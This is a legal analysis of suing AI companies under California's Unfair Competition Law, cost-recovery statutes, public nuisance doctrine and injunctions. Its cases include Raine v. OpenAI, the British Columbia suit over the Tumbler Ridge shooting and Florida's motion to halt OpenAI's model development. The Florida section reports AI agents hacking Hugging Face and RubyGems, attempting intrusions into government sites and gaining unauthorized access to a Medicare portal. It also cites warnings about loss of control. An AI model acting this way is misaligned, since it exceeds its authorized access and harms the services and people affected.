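Arizona and most other states prohibit deceptive and unfair business practices. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) also prohibits unlawful ones, so a business that breaks almost any other law, from a food-safety rule to a federal banking act, also violates the UCL. A plaintiff can then sue under the UCL even if the other law gives private parties no right to sue. Steptoe's *California's Unfair Competition Law and Consumers Legal Remedies Act 2025 Annual Overview* (2025), a law firm's guide for businesses, calls the UCL and a companion act "perhaps the most significant state-level consumer protection statutes" in the country.

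### The three limbs

The UCL covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and a plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three.

Under the unlawful limb, a court takes the rule of conduct from another law, which the California Supreme Court calls borrowing. In 1998 the court let a private group sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal statute against such sales left enforcement to public officials. It went further in *Rose v. Bank of America*, where customers accused the bank of violating the federal Truth in Savings Act by failing to disclose fee increases properly. Congress had given consumers a right to sue under that act in 1991 but repealed the right with effect from 2001. Justice Corrigan (2013) held for the court that the customers could sue under the UCL anyway. She reasoned that a UCL suit treats the violation as unfair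 competition under state law, which Congress had left in place, and does not enforce the federal act.

A plaintiff cannot use the UCL against conduct that another statute clearly permits, or where another statute bars the suit. The California Supreme Court set this limit on borrowing in 1999 in *Cel-Tech Communications, Inc. v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Co.*, which also shows how the unfair limb works. L.A. Cellular, a telephone company, had sold handsets below cost. The court concluded that this might be unfair even if the company lacked the intent to injure competitors that a more specific statute required.

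Stimmel Law points out that lower courts disagree about what "unfair" means when the plaintiff is a consumer rather than a competitor. Some weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, some ask whether it offends a policy stated in a particular law, and others apply the FTC's unfairness test. The fraudulent prong is close to the deception test that other states use, except that a private plaintiff normally must have relied on the false statement.

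### Lost money and the available remedies

Until 2004 anyone could sue a company under the UCL on behalf of the public, even if they had never dealt with it. Some lawyers used this to sue large numbers of small businesses, such as car-repair shops, over trivial violations and then offer to settle. Voters ended the practice with Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property "as a result of" the violation. The loss can be small. In 2011 the state Supreme Court let customers sue a lock maker because they had paid for locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." and would not otherwise have bought them.

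A private plaintiff who wins can get an injunction and restitution, which is the return of money the company took from the plaintiff. The UCL does not provide damages for pain, lost earnings or death. Private plaintiffs also cannot claim a company's profits from wrongdoing if the money was never theirs. Sheppard Mullin's *California Antitrust & Unfair Competition Law* summarizes the 2003 decision that set this rule.

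Public prosecutors, including the attorney general and some city attorneys, do not have to show that anyone lost money. They can seek an injunction and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, plus up to $2,500 more if the victim was elderly or disabled. California courts ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million in civil penalties over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The company argued that the penalties denied it due process, but the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Steptoe's *2023 Annual Overview of California's Unfair Competition Law* (2023).

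### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the ban on unlicensed therapy

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, at 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The family's main claims are wrongful death, product liability and negligence. The current complaint, the *First Amended Complaint* by their lawyers at Edelson PC, also includes a UCL claim against OpenAI's companies. That claim is based on alleged violations of two other laws, one that makes it a felony to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide and one that forbids practising psychology without a licence. The licensing law is easier to use in one respect, because the family would not have to prove that OpenAI acted deliberately.

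OpenAI allegedly broke the licensing law, section 2903 of the Business and Professions Code. The section treats psychotherapy as part of psychology, and defines it as using psychological methods to help people change feelings or behaviour that are "ineffectual or maladaptive". The Raines allege that ChatGPT did this with open-ended prompts and "clinical empathy". The licensing law alone gives a patient's family no right to sue. A prosecutor can charge a violation as a misdemeanour, and the state's Board of Psychology can ask a court for an injunction.

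The UCL supplies that right only if Adam lost money. He had paid $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus since at least January 2025. His payments from January until his death total about $80, and the UCL claim can recover little more than that. Any compensation for his death must come from the other claims. The injunction could matter much more. The family wants it to require OpenAI to end conversations about self-harm automatically, check users' ages, add warnings and parental controls, and delete models built from minors' conversations that it obtained without proper safeguards.

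The claim is most likely to fail on the definition of psychotherapy. The complaint paraphrases section 2903 but omits the condition that the psychological methods be used "in a professional relationship". A teenager who first asks for help with geometry does not obviously have such a relationship with OpenAI, even if he later confides in the chatbot as he would in a therapist. The definition also concerns helping someone to overcome harmful feelings, whereas the Raines allege that ChatGPT made Adam's worse. They can correctly reply that an incompetent therapist is still practising therapy, but this assumes that ChatGPT was offering therapy.

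OpenAI can also dispute that the alleged violation caused Adam to lose money, since he used ChatGPT for schoolwork and might have subscribed anyway. The company's main public defence does not help it against the UCL claim, because it concerns the cause of Adam's death rather than his reason for paying. In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told the chatbot of suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

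Even if the Raines overcome both problems, California judges may decline to decide a UCL claim that would require them to do a regulator's job. Deciding for every user in the state when a chatbot's sympathy becomes psychotherapy might be part of that job.

The family could still rely on the law's other two prongs, which prohibit unfair and fraudulent practices. Under two of the competing tests for unfairness, they allege that counselling a minor without involving a parent violates a policy in California's Health and Safety Code, and that the harm outweighs any benefit. They also allege that OpenAI marketed the model as safe while knowing that its safeguards routinely failed.

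The lost-money rule distinguishes between victims in strange ways. If Adam had used the free version of ChatGPT, his parents could not have cited a subscription fee as lost money, even if every conversation had been the same. In April 2026 the Raines' lawyers also filed seven suits with UCL claims for families affected by the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Edelson PC (2026). The victims were not the ones using the chatbot. Their families might satisfy the rule with medical or funeral bills, but OpenAI never received that money and so cannot return it, which would leave an injunction as the only remedy under the UCL.

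### What courts have decided

No court has issued a reported ruling on whether a chatbot's maker violates the UCL by practising psychotherapy without a licence. The parents of Zane Shamblin, another young ChatGPT user who died by suicide, have also argued that it does. McGuireWoods (2025) calls the argument "unconventional".

Procedure explains much of the delay. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge combined *Raine* with 11 other suits against OpenAI, over the Raines' objection. The order, Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also halted all challenges to the complaints until another judge took charge of the group. Bernard and Hendrix report that in October the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law helped file four more suits, which it expects to be added to the group. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*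 (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April to pause a related case about a man who killed his mother and then himself. That case includes a UCL claim, but the ruling concerned only whether the suit should wait for the state courts.

The most useful precedent so far is *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case in which authors objected to the use of their books to train ChatGPT. In February 2024, a federal judge dismissed their UCL claims of unlawful and fraudulent competition but kept the claim of unfair competition, according to Akin Gump's *More Allegations Against OpenAI Dismissed* (2024). The unlawful-competition claim relied on a federal ban on removing copyright information, and it failed because the judge found that the authors had not adequately alleged a violation of that ban. The Raines' licensing theory will fail in the same way if section 2903 does not cover ChatGPT's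 conversations with Adam. The judge later held that federal copyright law displaced the authors' unfair-competition claim, which left only their claim for direct copyright infringement, according to Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*.

Some plaintiffs' lawyers also bring negligence claims under the Business and Professions Code. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists negligence under the "Cal. Business Code" as well as a UCL violation. A negligence claim can lead to damages, which would be worth far more than a refund of subscription fees, but it would require proof that the violation caused the injury.

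### San Francisco's suit against nude-image sites

A government plaintiff has already used the UCL to get AI products taken offline. On August 15, 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 popular websites that use AI to make fake nude images of real women and girls (San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024)). He accused them of violating the UCL and state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography (Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024)).

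The city had to borrow these laws through the Unfair Competition Law because a city lawyer cannot prosecute federal crimes. Victims can sue under some of these laws, but they rarely know whom to sue. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that it is almost impossible to determine which website generated an image. The city can sue over a site's business as a whole, without tracing any particular image to a victim who lost money.

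In the first settlement, in mid-2025, Briver LLC, which allegedly ran two of the sites, accepted a permanent injunction and a $100,000 penalty (Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case*, 2025). By then 10 sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California (San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*). By February 2026 the number was 11, and a second defendant, Richard Tang, had settled. The city had served eight defendants and expected default judgments, which a court can enter when a defendant fails to respond, against at least three more.

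Briver's penalty equals the UCL maximum for only 40 violations, which is very few for a business that produces images on demand. The closures are the more important result, though they show only that particular sites became unavailable in one state, not that people are making fewer fake nudes. The city acknowledged in its complaint, as quoted by KQED, that older open-source models without safeguards "continue to circulate online", so a new operator can start again cheaply.

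The suit has also barely tested the law of borrowing, because the known outcomes are settlements and expected defaults. Even if contested, it would have been simpler than *Raine*, because making nude images is the whole purpose of these sites, whereas OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is a general product that some people happen to use for emotional support.

### Closing gaps or overriding legislatures

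The nude-image suit is a good argument for borrowing. Lawmakers had already prohibited the conduct, and Chiu told Mantzarlis that his office was surprised to find nobody else had taken action against the sites. Regulators and prosecutors will always miss some violations, particularly when a product is new. Private UCL suits also involve fairly modest sums. Lawyers have much less reason to bring a weak case for a plaintiff who can recover only a subscription fee than to bring one under CIPA, which allows $5,000 per violation. Borrowing CIPA through the UCL would add little, since injured people can already sue under CIPA itself.

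However, legislators often withhold a right to sue on purpose. A licensing board can overlook a technical violation, or decide that a chatbot that comforts lonely people does more good than harm. A private plaintiff doesn't exercise that discretion on the public's behalf, and may want a court to decide what counts as psychotherapy for every chatbot in California without the Board of Psychology taking part. Borrowing a criminal law raises a further concern, because the Raines would have to prove only that OpenAI more likely than not committed the felony of encouraging a suicide, and OpenAI would have none of the protections of a criminal trial. The result in *Rose* is the hardest to defend on this view, because Congress had deliberately abolished the private suits that the UCL then allowed in another form.

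The objection is weaker when the borrowed law is Californian. The state's legislators know how the UCL works and can prevent borrowing, as they did in the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which bars private suits under other laws based on violations of the Act. The psychology licensing law has no such clause, so its silence about private suits is hard to read as a decision to forbid them.

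It is less clear whether SB 53, California's law on AI developers' safety frameworks, can support a UCL claim. Only the attorney general can recover penalties under SB 53, but restitution under the UCL is not a penalty. If a company broke its own framework, a paying subscriber could try to sue under the UCL over the SB 53 violation. The subscriber would have to show that they lost money because the company broke its safety promise.

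## Governments suing to recover public costs

Taxpayers often pay for the harm a product does. After a mass shooting, they pay for police, ambulances, surgery, counselling and sometimes a new building. Restitution under the UCL doesn't cover this spending, and ordinary negligence law usually doesn't either.

### The default rule

In 1983 a US federal appeals court ruled that Flagstaff, Arizona, could not make a railway pay for the city's emergency response after tank cars of liquefied petroleum gas derailed there. Judge Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, held that the public as a whole bears the cost of such services, even if someone's negligence made them necessary. He reasoned that people already pay for these services through taxes and have bought insurance on that basis, so any change should come from a legislature. A California appeals court took the same view in 1986,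 when San Luis Obispo County tried to charge anti-nuclear demonstrators for policing them.

The rule has exceptions. A driver who knocks down a traffic light must pay for it, because the city is suing over its own property. Legislatures have added others, such as a California law under which a person who negligently starts a fire can owe the cost of putting it out.

Health spending is also hard to recover because the government's loss results from an injury to someone else. Traditionally, a government could recover the money only by taking over the patient's claim, with all its weaknesses. This was little use against tobacco companies, which for decades defeated nearly every smoker's lawsuit, often by arguing that the smoker had known the risks. A province that had treated 100,000 smokers would have had to answer that argument separately for each one.

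### British Columbia's tobacco and opioid statutes

A judge struck down British Columbia's 1997 tobacco statute in 2000 because it reached too far beyond the province's borders, and the legislature passed a revised version the same year. The new act gives the province its own claim against tobacco manufacturers for the cost of treating diseases that their wrongdoing helped cause. Because the claim belongs to the government, it doesn't matter whether a particular smoker could have won a lawsuit.

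The province can use statistics to prove its case for the population as a whole, without identifying individual patients. Once it proves the same basic facts that its broader 2024 bill would require, including a breach of duty such as misleading smokers about the risks, the court presumes that people would not have smoked without the breach and that smoking made some of them ill.

Suppose that a fifth of adults smoke and that smokers get lung cancer at 20 times the rate of non-smokers. About 79% of lung cancers would then be due to smoking. If the province had spent $100 million treating lung cancer since the breach began, it could recover about $79 million. The act divides this sum by market share, so a company that sold 40% of the cigarettes would owe about $32 million. The company could reduce that amount by proving that some of its customers would have smoked even if it had told them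 the truth. Companies that conspired can each be liable for their combined share.

British Columbia passed a similar act for opioids in 2018. It covers wholesalers as well as manufacturers and lets the province sue on behalf of other Canadian governments.

The Supreme Court of Canada has upheld both statutes. In *British Columbia v. Imperial Tobacco* (2005), the companies objected that the tobacco act punished conduct outside the province, applied retroactively and denied them a fair trial. The court unanimously rejected these arguments, holding that the act concerned health spending within British Columbia, that legislatures may pass retroactive laws outside criminal law, and that a fair civil trial does not require the traditional rules of evidence. In *Sanis Health v. British Columbia* (2024), drug companies challenged the province's power to sue on behalf of other governments. The court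 upheld that power six to one, partly because any government can opt out.

British Columbia first sued tobacco companies in 1998, but an Ontario court did not approve a national settlement until March 2025, for C$32.5 billion with three companies. No province's case reached a verdict, so the formula has served mainly as a threat in negotiations.

### Florida's Medicaid amendments

Florida passed a similar law in 1994, three years before British Columbia. The law amended Florida's statute for recovering state spending on Medicaid, which covers health care for people with low incomes. The amendments let the state sue a manufacturer directly, prove causation with statistics and divide liability by market share. They also stopped companies from blaming the smoker as a defense. Legislators voted to repeal the amendments a year later, but Governor Lawton Chiles vetoed the repeal.

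The Florida Supreme Court upheld most of the law in 1996 by a single vote. It struck down a provision that let the state keep patients' identities secret, because a company could not rebut a presumption about people it could not identify. In 2018, by contrast, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to order British Columbia to give Philip Morris its health databases, even with patients' names removed. An American state that copied British Columbia's statute would therefore risk having a court strike down part of it.

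Florida settled with the tobacco companies in 1997 for $11.3 billion. Most other states had no such statute, but 46 other states shared in a $206 billion settlement the next year. The statutes may still have mattered. Iowa's Supreme Court had rejected some of that state's ordinary claims as too remote, and the companies settled partly because they didn't know how other courts would rule.

### Recovering the cost of one patient's care

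British Columbia also has a general Health Care Costs Recovery Act, in force since 2009. If a shopper breaks a hip because a supermarket left oil on the floor, the province can recover the cost of the surgery from the supermarket. A shopper who sues must include the province's costs in the claim, and the province can also sue directly. Whoever sues must prove that the supermarket's negligence caused that shopper's injury. The act makes no presumption about a population, does not divide liability by market share, and covers only health care costs.

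### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, where she had been a pupil, before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia reported that another 27 people were wounded.

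OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous year. According to the families' complaints, as Legal Newsline summarizes them, an automated system flagged her activity in June 2025, and a specialized safety team decided that she posed "a credible and specific threat of gun violence against real people". The families say that OpenAI's leaders overruled the team and did not notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), because a warning would have set a precedent.

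OpenAI acknowledges that it considered calling the police and decided not to, CP24 (2026) reported. It says the conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral. It also did not discover the second account she opened after the ban until police released her name. The company later told Canadian lawmakers that it would have referred her to police under its updated rules, according to Claims Journal (2026). In an April letter to the town, Sam Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

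The apology and the new rules show that OpenAI regrets the decision, but they don't establish that it was negligent. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove an earlier fault, because that would discourage such improvements. The conversations would be better evidence. OpenAI refused to give them to the province, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (Weichel, 2026), so outsiders cannot yet judge how clear the warning was.

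### British Columbia v. OpenAI

In July 2026 British Columbia announced that it had hired law firms in Vancouver and California to pursue OpenAI and its "decision-makers" over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. Some of the families had already sued in California. Thirty more people who were at the shooting sued on September 2, and Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit in federal court in San Francisco on September 21. It is working with the local school board, according to Omid's *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting* (2026).

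TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes two claims, that OpenAI designed an unsafe product and that it acted negligently. The province also alleges that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe while its protections were "inadequate and unenforced". Press accounts of the complaint mention no recovery statute. The province seeks past and future spending on the emergency response to a shooting and on the town's recovery, and an order changing how OpenAI handles threats of violence. OpenAI called the shooting "an unspeakable tragedy" and said it would keep working with governments and police. No court has issued a reported ruling on the suit.

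A new school is probably the largest item. The school and a health centre together cost C$200 million, according to a headline from the radio station CKOM, but the federal government is paying part of that, and British Columbia can hardly recover the federal share. The province has already begun demolishing the old building.

British Columbia compares its suit against OpenAI with its cases against tobacco, opioid and vaping companies. The suits are more alike in motive than in legal position. In the tobacco and opioid cases, a statute gave the province a claim and presumed causation. In the OpenAI suit, it seems to be relying on the same law as any other plaintiff.

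### Why a Canadian statute may not travel

The province had no cost-recovery statute that fit the case. Its tobacco and opioid acts each cover only one kind of product. A broader bill introduced in 2024 would probably have covered chatbots, but the government put it on hold that April after social-media companies agreed to talks about online safety. The general Health Care Costs Recovery Act could in principle cover hospital care for the wounded, but not the cost of a school or police overtime.

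Even a suitable statute might not have helped much in San Francisco. American courts traditionally refuse to collect another country's taxes or enforce its penalties. In 2001 a federal appeals court relied on this rule to dismiss a suit in which Canada sought lost taxes and policing costs from the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds over cigarette smuggling. Compensation for a shooting is not a tax, so the rule might not apply. But a judge could still hesitate to enforce a claim that a foreign legislature created for its own government. A court that applies foreign law also normally keeps its own procedures, so it might treat the rules on statistics and presumptions as procedure and not apply them.

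Foreign governments suing without a recovery statute have also done badly in American courts. Guatemala, Nicaragua and Ukraine sued tobacco companies for their health costs, and an appeals court in Washington ruled in 2001 that their losses were too remote from the companies' conduct.

British Columbia will therefore have to persuade the court that OpenAI owed a duty to the province itself. Under California law, a person usually has no duty to warn others about a third party. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which the state Supreme Court required therapists to protect a person whom a patient threatens. If OpenAI's staff did identify a credible threat to real people, there is a respectable case for extending that duty to the company, but it would be owed to the pupils and teachers rather than to the province. California also generally bars negligence claims for purely financial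 losses, and the 1986 ruling on the demonstrators is a direct obstacle to recovering the cost of the police response.

The school may be easier to include, because public bodies can sue over damage to their own property. OpenAI can reply that a gunman does not make a building unusable and that demolishing it was a choice. That would be narrowly true, but few people would expect children to return to those classrooms. American school districts have a comparable dispute with social-media companies, which they want to pay for counselling and other costs of pupils' compulsive use. A state judge in Los Angeles rejected the districts' claims in June 2024, but in October 2024 a federal judge in Oakland let much of their negligence case proceed. British Columbia has sued in the same federal district.

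OpenAI has asked the court to send the families' cases to Canada, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). If it makes the same request in the province's case, a move to Canada may hurt it, because British Columbia's legislature could pass a cost-recovery statute for AI and apply it to past events, as it did with tobacco. The Supreme Court of Canada has already approved that technique.

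### One event and a human killer

The tobacco statutes addressed the problem that nobody can tell which smoker's cancer came from a company's lies, although statistics can show how many cancers smoking causes in a large population. Tumbler Ridge does not raise that problem because the shooting was a single event. Statistics cannot show whether a phone call would have stopped it, and market share is irrelevant when the complaint concerns one company's decision.

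In a civil trial, the province must show that a call to the police would more likely than not have prevented the shooting. Its complaint says that one telephone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy," which is a weaker claim. The police would have had to take the report seriously, find the shooter, and have legal grounds to detain her or remove any guns. The effect of their action would also have had to last for the eight months between the flag and the shooting. OpenAI says that the families' cases involve local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools, which suggests that it will blame those institutions. Since the RCMP polices Tumbler Ridge under contract with the province, some of that blame could fall on the province itself.

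The killer's own choice may not protect OpenAI, because an intervening crime does not excuse a defendant whose fault was failing to guard against that crime. The outcome therefore depends largely on what OpenAI's reviewers read, which discovery should reveal.

A recovery statute like the 2024 bill would have spared the province much of this work by presuming that OpenAI's breach led to the harm. That presumption is much harder to justify here than in the tobacco cases, where courts needed it because proving causation for each person was impossible on that scale. In a trial about one shooting, the parties can examine the chat logs and question the police officers.

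Recovery statutes would suit more diffuse harms from AI, such as extra hospital admissions for self-harm among heavy chatbot users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. That figure measures how many people in crisis use ChatGPT, and some of them may be better off for having talked to it. A government would need to know how many fewer people would be in crisis without ChatGPT, and nobody has an estimate of that comparable to those for smoking and lung cancer.

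### Suing or requiring a report

In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, the lawyer Kyla Lee argues that the province chose a slower route than legislation. Writing before the suit was filed, she called it "a years-long bet on an untested duty of care". The legislature could instead pass a law in a single session requiring companies to report credible threats to the police. Ujjal Dosanjh, a former attorney general of the province, also favours such a law. There is precedent for it, since British Columbia already requires hospitals to tell the police about gunshot and stab wounds.

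A statute would also be clearer than a verdict. It could define which threats count, who must report them and how quickly, while other companies would learn from a jury's finding of negligence only that OpenAI's decision was unreasonable on these facts. A statute would bind every company that serves the province. It would also avoid the argument over causation, since a company that failed to report would break the law whether or not anyone was hurt.

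Drafting a reporting duty would be harder than Kyla Lee suggests. An OpenAI executive quoted by MobileSyrup says that the company has more than a billion users and leaves the hardest decisions to human judgment, within standards meant to balance safety and privacy. If its systems flagged one user in 100,000 each year, a duty to report every flag would send the police 10,000 names a year, including many novelists and angry teenagers who pose no threat. A duty to report only threats that a human reviewer found credible and specific would be much narrower. On the families' account, it would have covered Tumbler Ridge, but it might also discourage companies from looking for threats.

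The province's best reply is that a reporting law would not pay for anything that has already happened. It wants British Columbians "not left bearing the costs of corporate wrongdoings", according to The Standard's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*, and it has promised the proceeds to the town. A suit also gives it a way to obtain the conversations that OpenAI refused to hand over, which would help legislators decide where to set the threshold for reporting. Attorney General Niki Sharma has also sent federal ministers proposals to amend the Criminal Code to create a "pathway to human accountability for AI's actions". But those amendments depend on Ottawa, and the suit does not prevent the province from passing its own reporting law. Kyla Lee has the better argument if the aim is to prevent another shooting.

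### Medicaid claims and public nuisance in the United States

No US state appears to have brought a Medicaid recovery claim against an AI company. A state could try to recover what Medicaid spent on a teenager who harmed herself after talking to a chatbot, but it would face the same dispute over causation as her family would, and the sum at stake would be small. To sue for thousands of patients at once, the state would need both a law like Florida's 1994 amendments and the missing statistics.

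States have instead turned to public nuisance, an old judge-made doctrine that many legislatures have written into statute. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as the use of a road or clean water. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege a public nuisance, as does California. The doctrine attracts states because a court can order the defendant to abate the nuisance or pay for someone else to do it, which can cost far more than any civil penalty.

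In the leading California example, ten cities and counties sued companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. In 2014 a judge ordered three of the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing the paint. An appeals court limited the order to houses built before 1951, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. The plaintiffs had to prove not only that the companies sold the paint, but that they promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous.

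Other courts have refused to apply public nuisance law to products at all. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that public nuisance does not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. Ohio's highest court ruled in 2024 that the state's product-liability statute had abolished such claims. The courts worried that almost any product that injures many people could count as a nuisance, which would let governments avoid the limits of product-liability law. The same concern applies to chatbots, where harm to users mostly happens one person at a time and in private.

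Abatement also pays only to reduce ongoing harm. It would not reimburse British Columbia for the cost of ambulances last February, and under California's nuisance law only the state's own officials can sue on the public's behalf. California's attorney general can bring such a suit, but he would have to explain what abatement would involve for ChatGPT. In lead paint cases, the money pays contractors to strip the paint from walls and windows. For a chatbot, it might pay for crisis lines and school counsellors, but only OpenAI can change the model, which is the source of the alleged nuisance.

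## Court orders that would govern how models are built and tested

A judge can order OpenAI to retrain ChatGPT or bar the company from building another model until it meets some condition. Florida has asked a county court for such a ban.

Judges can issue such orders under consumer-protection and nuisance laws because these laws let them prevent violations as well as punish them. The laws are very general. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, for example, does little more than prohibit businesses from deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly. But once a judge finds a violation, the judge can specify what the company must do from then on and punish disobedience as contempt. The Florida act expressly allows "reasonable restrictions upon the future activities" of a defendant. Such an order can work much like a regulation, except that it binds only one company and nobody outside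 the case had a chance to comment on it.

Courts were setting operating rules for companies before most regulators existed. In 1907 the US Supreme Court ruled for Georgia in a nuisance suit against two copper smelters just over the border in Tennessee, whose sulphur fumes were destroying Georgia's forests and crops. In 1915 it issued an order much like the rule an environmental agency might write today. It limited one smelter to 20 tons of sulphur a day in the growing season and 40 tons a day the rest of the year, and appointed a Vanderbilt University scientist to monitor it.

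### What a judge must find

To get a temporary injunction in a Florida court, a plaintiff must show that it is substantially likely to win, that it will likely suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that money would not be an adequate remedy, and that the injunction would serve the public interest. Federal courts use a similar test and also compare the hardship to each side. AI companies must meet the same requirements when they seek an injunction. In August 2026, xAI asked a federal court to block Minnesota's law against AI "nudification", and the state replied that the company had shown neither irreparable harm nor likely success (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt*, 2026).

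The order must also be specific enough to obey. Florida's rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring to another document. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have a "reasonably designed" data-security program. The court said the order held the company to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". LabMD could not have known whether it was complying, so it would have been unfair for a judge to punish it for violating the order.

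A state can meet the test for a preliminary injunction more easily than a private plaintiff can. When a Florida government enforces a law that protects public health or safety, the state's appeals courts generally presume irreparable harm and don't ask whether money would be enough, because they reason that the legislature has already decided the conduct is harmful. California's Supreme Court adopted a weaker presumption in 1983. Courts there presume that the public interest favours a government that will probably win, but a company can rebut this by showing that the order would do it grave harm. A Florida judge can also excuse the state from posting a bond, which normally compensates a defendant if the injunction proves to be a mistake. The state must still show that it will probably win. Federal courts have become less generous to government plaintiffs, because the US Supreme Court held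 in 2024 that a labour agency must meet the ordinary test, but that ruling does not bind state courts applying state law.

The presumption of irreparable harm matters a great deal for AI because judges who apply it don't have to estimate the probability of harm, and the gravest harms that states fear are unlikely. If there were a 1% chance that an escaped agent would shut down Florida's power grid in the next year, at a cost of $50 billion, an insurer would treat that as a loss of $500 million a year. But a judge applying the ordinary test would probably refuse the order, because the US Supreme Court held in a 2008 case about navy sonar and whales that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough.

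### Florida's complaint

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, in the circuit court for Highlands County. The complaint opens with a screenshot of ChatGPT's parental-control policy, according to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026), and "Not so" is the full text of the first numbered paragraph below it.

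The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Four are under the trade-practices act:

- **Unfair practices**, including "maintaining a dangerous product without adequate safety testing".
- **Unconscionable practices**, because users must accept take-it-or-leave-it terms for a product they cannot properly evaluate.
- **Deception** about ChatGPT's safety, abilities, testing and human-like qualities.
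- **Violations of the federal children's privacy law**, which Florida treats as unfair practices under its own act, much as a plaintiff would borrow a federal law through California's UCL.

Five more counts rest on judge-made law: negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, and fraudulent misrepresentation. The last count is public nuisance. All but the fraud count name Altman personally. The state alleges that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and pushed out the GPT-4o model without sufficient safety review.

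Florida's list of harms includes suicides, teenage addiction, "cognitive decline" and the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Uthmeier has compared ChatGPT to a human accomplice in the shooting and opened a separate criminal case. OpenAI says the chatbot is not responsible and only gave information widely available online, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The main court orders the state sought in June were fairly conventional. They would require OpenAI to get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13, stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks, and warn users about those risks. The state also sought a permanent ban on every practice in the complaint that broke the trade-practices act or the nuisance statutes. The ban could in principle cover inadequate testing, but the state did not ask the court to stop OpenAI from building models.

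### The motion of September 28

By late September, after OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face in July and other incidents had followed, Florida wanted much more. On September 28, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction that would cover Altman as well as the company, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Less than three weeks earlier, Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) had reported that a federal judge had returned the case to state court.

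Florida's central request is that OpenAI stop developing what the state calls a "reckless, unacceptably risky product" unless it has "third-party approved safety guardrails" (quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development*, 2026). The state also wants to bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), it further asks that OpenAI stop collecting young children's data without consent, misstating ChatGPT's safety and accuracy, giving it human-like features such as first-person language, and using techniques that prolong conversations.

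Florida argues for the ban on new models largely on nuisance grounds. It calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man" and credits divine grace that no OpenAI agent has "compromised a water supply or shut down a power grid -- yet". Its evidence includes the Hugging Face attack, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian Medicare portal. Florida also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that most of those investigated so far had caused no known real-world harm.

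Florida's motion uses the industry's own warnings to support the injunction. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, had said there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. An OpenAI essay and an open letter from 1,300 people working in AI had called for enforced slowdowns if necessary. Florida concludes that OpenAI and Altman have publicly endorsed the injunction and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

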